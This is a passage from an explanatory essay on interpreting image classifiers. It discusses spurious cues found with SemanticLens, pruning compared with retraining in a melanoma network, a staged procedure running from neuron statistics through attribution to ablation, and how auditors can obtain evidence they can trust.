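In ResNet50v2, an image classifier, the neurons that contributed to "ox" included some for palm trees, carts and Indian people, apparently because many photographs of oxen show the animals working in fields. To test how much these cues matter, the researchers generated images that contained them but no ox. A real photograph of an ox would get a higher "ox" score than a generated image more than 98% of the time when the generated image had one cue, and 91% of the time when it had all three. With all three, "ox" was among the network's top five labels for over half of the generated images, so the cues do affect the network, though they rarely raise the "ox" score above that of a real ox photograph.

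Dreyer and colleagues also examined 26 other classes and found that neurons for irrelevant or background features contributed to every one, for example snow to "shovel" and children to "screwdriver". This is weaker evidence than the test with oxen because it depends on CLIP's labels and on attribution, and because a small contribution may never change a decision.

The medical experiment is more informative about ablation. The researchers studied a network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions and found neurons that responded to plasters, rulers and red skin. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer. Separately, they retrained the network on images with these features added at random. Both approaches improved accuracy on clean images, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. But reddening the images still lowered the pruned network's accuracy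 on non-melanoma images by over 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to reddening. The remaining neurons probably carried some of the same information as those removed, like the second ear detector in the earlier example.

SemanticLens also scores how clear a neuron's meaning is, using CLIP or a comparable model to measure how similar the photographs that activate it most are to one another. Dreyer and colleagues compared this and similar scores with the judgements of more than 218 people in 15-minute online tasks, and found correlations above 0.74. The scores match people's impressions of the photographs fairly well, but they ignore moderate activations. The study also didn't test whether people find more faults when they use SemanticLens.

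### Adding active classes to a semantic dictionary

Szeliga proposes combining active-class analysis with semantic dictionaries and says that this would require relaxing "some of the assumptions", but does not name them. The most likely one is that each photograph belongs to exactly one class, since a single photograph can contain fur, a snout and grass.

The requirement that groups not overlap is easier to relax than the thesis implies. Welch's test needs the two groups within each comparison to be separate, but groups in different comparisons can overlap. A researcher can compare photographs with and without fur, then compare the same photographs with and without grass.

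For the Labrador in the earlier example, the combined dictionary might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Picture | Activation | Standard deviations above average | Concepts that raise the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2.5 | 1 | Fur, gravel |
| Dog's snout | 0.8 | 5 | Dog's snout |

The third column corrects for the fur channel's high average, and the last column shows that gravel could also explain the first entry. The last column should include only concepts that raise the activation substantially, and not all active classes do.

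The additional columns need no more forward passes, but someone has to label the photographs. Judging 500 photographs for 20 concepts at two seconds per judgement would take about five and a half hours. Separating concepts that usually appear together, such as fur and ears, would also require photographs that contain one without the other.

A simple experiment could test whether the combination is worthwhile. People would judge whether the picture in each dictionary entry matches what is in that part of the photograph, for 100 entries with a second concept and 100 without. If the entries with a second concept weren't wrong more often than those without, the statistics would add little to the dictionary.

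### A combined procedure

The low cost of neuron statistics makes them a good first step. Each later step can then refute a conclusion from the one before.

A researcher can begin by recording activations on two separate samples of 500 photographs. The researcher then keeps the neurons whose activations differ substantially between classes, differ by more than they do with shuffled labels, and show the same pattern in both samples. The researcher also keeps any neuron with an unusually high maximum, because this step would otherwise discard rare detectors such as the one for seaplane floats. If one of the remaining neurons has much higher activations for ships and airplanes than for the other classes, it looks like a detector for these vehicles.

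The next step is to look at photographs from across the neuron's range of activation, and then at several drawings. These can refute an interpretation based on the averages. If the neuron also responds to blue cars and to birds in the sky, and the drawings are plain blue, it probably detects blue. Photographs should come first because they take less work to obtain and people usually do better with them. Drawings help most when two things nearly always appear together, such as wings and sky.

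A neuron with a clear meaning may still have little effect on the output, so the third step is to use attribution to estimate its effect in individual photographs. Suppose the network labels a photograph of a bird against the sky "airplane", which scores 0.5 higher than "bird". If the blue neuron contributes 0.9 to that lead, it may well be responsible for the error. If it contributes almost nothing in this or any other photograph, the researcher can set it aside.

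Finally, to test the attribution, the researcher can switch the neuron off for the same photographs and compare the effect with that of switching off random neurons in the same layer. If the neuron contributes 0.9 to a lead of 0.5, switching it off should change the label. If the label doesn't change, either the attribution was wrong or other neurons compensate. If recolouring the sky changes the label but switching off the neuron doesn't, the network is probably also using blue through other neurons, and the researcher should switch them off as a group.

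With 20 neurons left after the first step, the procedure takes about 73,000 forward and 52,000 backward passes. This includes visualising the 20 neurons, tracing them in 500 photographs, and switching off each of them and 20 randomly chosen neurons. Visualising and switching off every neuron would take 4.7 million forward and 3.9 million backward passes.

The procedure can't find a concept that the network represents across many neurons if no single neuron stands out. In that case, researchers can apply the same steps to the elements of a learned dictionary.

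### Four common jobs

Not every job needs the full procedure. The table gives a starting point for four of them.

| Job | Start with | Check by | Likeliest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one contested decision | Attribution | Editing the photograph and running it again | Explaining the winning score but not its lead over the alternative |
| Finding reliance on an irrelevant cue | Groups of similar heat maps | Adding and removing the cue | Looking only for cues one already suspects |
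| Surveying an unfamiliar model | Neuron statistics | Repeating them on a different sample | Assuming that a concept is absent because no neuron matches it |
| Giving evidence to an outside auditor | Neuron statistics on inputs the auditor chooses | Letting the auditor run ablations and altered inputs | Showing only the clearest examples |

Suppose a dog's owner asks why a network labelled a photograph of the dog "horse". A leg neuron might contribute 2.0 to "horse" and 1.9 to "dog", while a neuron for open fields contributes 0.8 and 0.1. The leg neuron contributes more to the "horse" score, but it adds only 0.1 to the lead of "horse" over "dog", while the field neuron adds 0.7. Carter and colleagues used the same subtraction to find out what distinguishes a snorkeller from a scuba diver. A researcher can check the explanation by replacing the field with a carpet and running the network again.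 The explanation applies only to this photograph, which may be enough for the owner.

When searching for irrelevant cues, grouping heat maps doesn't require anyone to name the cue beforehand. Searching neurons by text is quicker when someone already suspects a specific cue, such as watermarks. Dreyer and colleagues also inspected the neurons that matched none of their listed concepts, and so found the ones for palm trees and Indian people. Cues need testing together as well as separately, since the three ox cues had a larger effect in combination. A person still has to decide which cues are irrelevant. Water, for example, may be reasonable evidence for a ship.

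A survey covers only what its sample contains, so the second sample should come from a different source if possible. Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron for Angus or Hereford cattle in ResNet50v2 and suggested that more training data on these breeds might help. But the network might recognise an Angus from a combination of neurons, such as those for black fur and body shape. Testing the network on photographs of Angus cattle would better show whether it needs more data. For a model without useful class labels, an activation atlas or a clustering algorithm can replace the averages by class.

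An auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the developer's choice of examples. The developer should state in advance what each neuron supposedly detects and what will happen when it is switched off, and the auditor should then choose the photographs. Feature visualisations are poor evidence because the developer can manipulate them. Even neuron-level evidence that hasn't been manipulated should supplement, not replace, tests of the model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, warns that researchers must solve many problems before the field can deliver many of its practical benefits.

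For example, the developer of the melanoma network could truthfully report that it had found and removed 40 neurons for plasters, rulers and red skin, and that accuracy had improved. The auditor would have to test the network on reddened images to discover that red skin still misled it.
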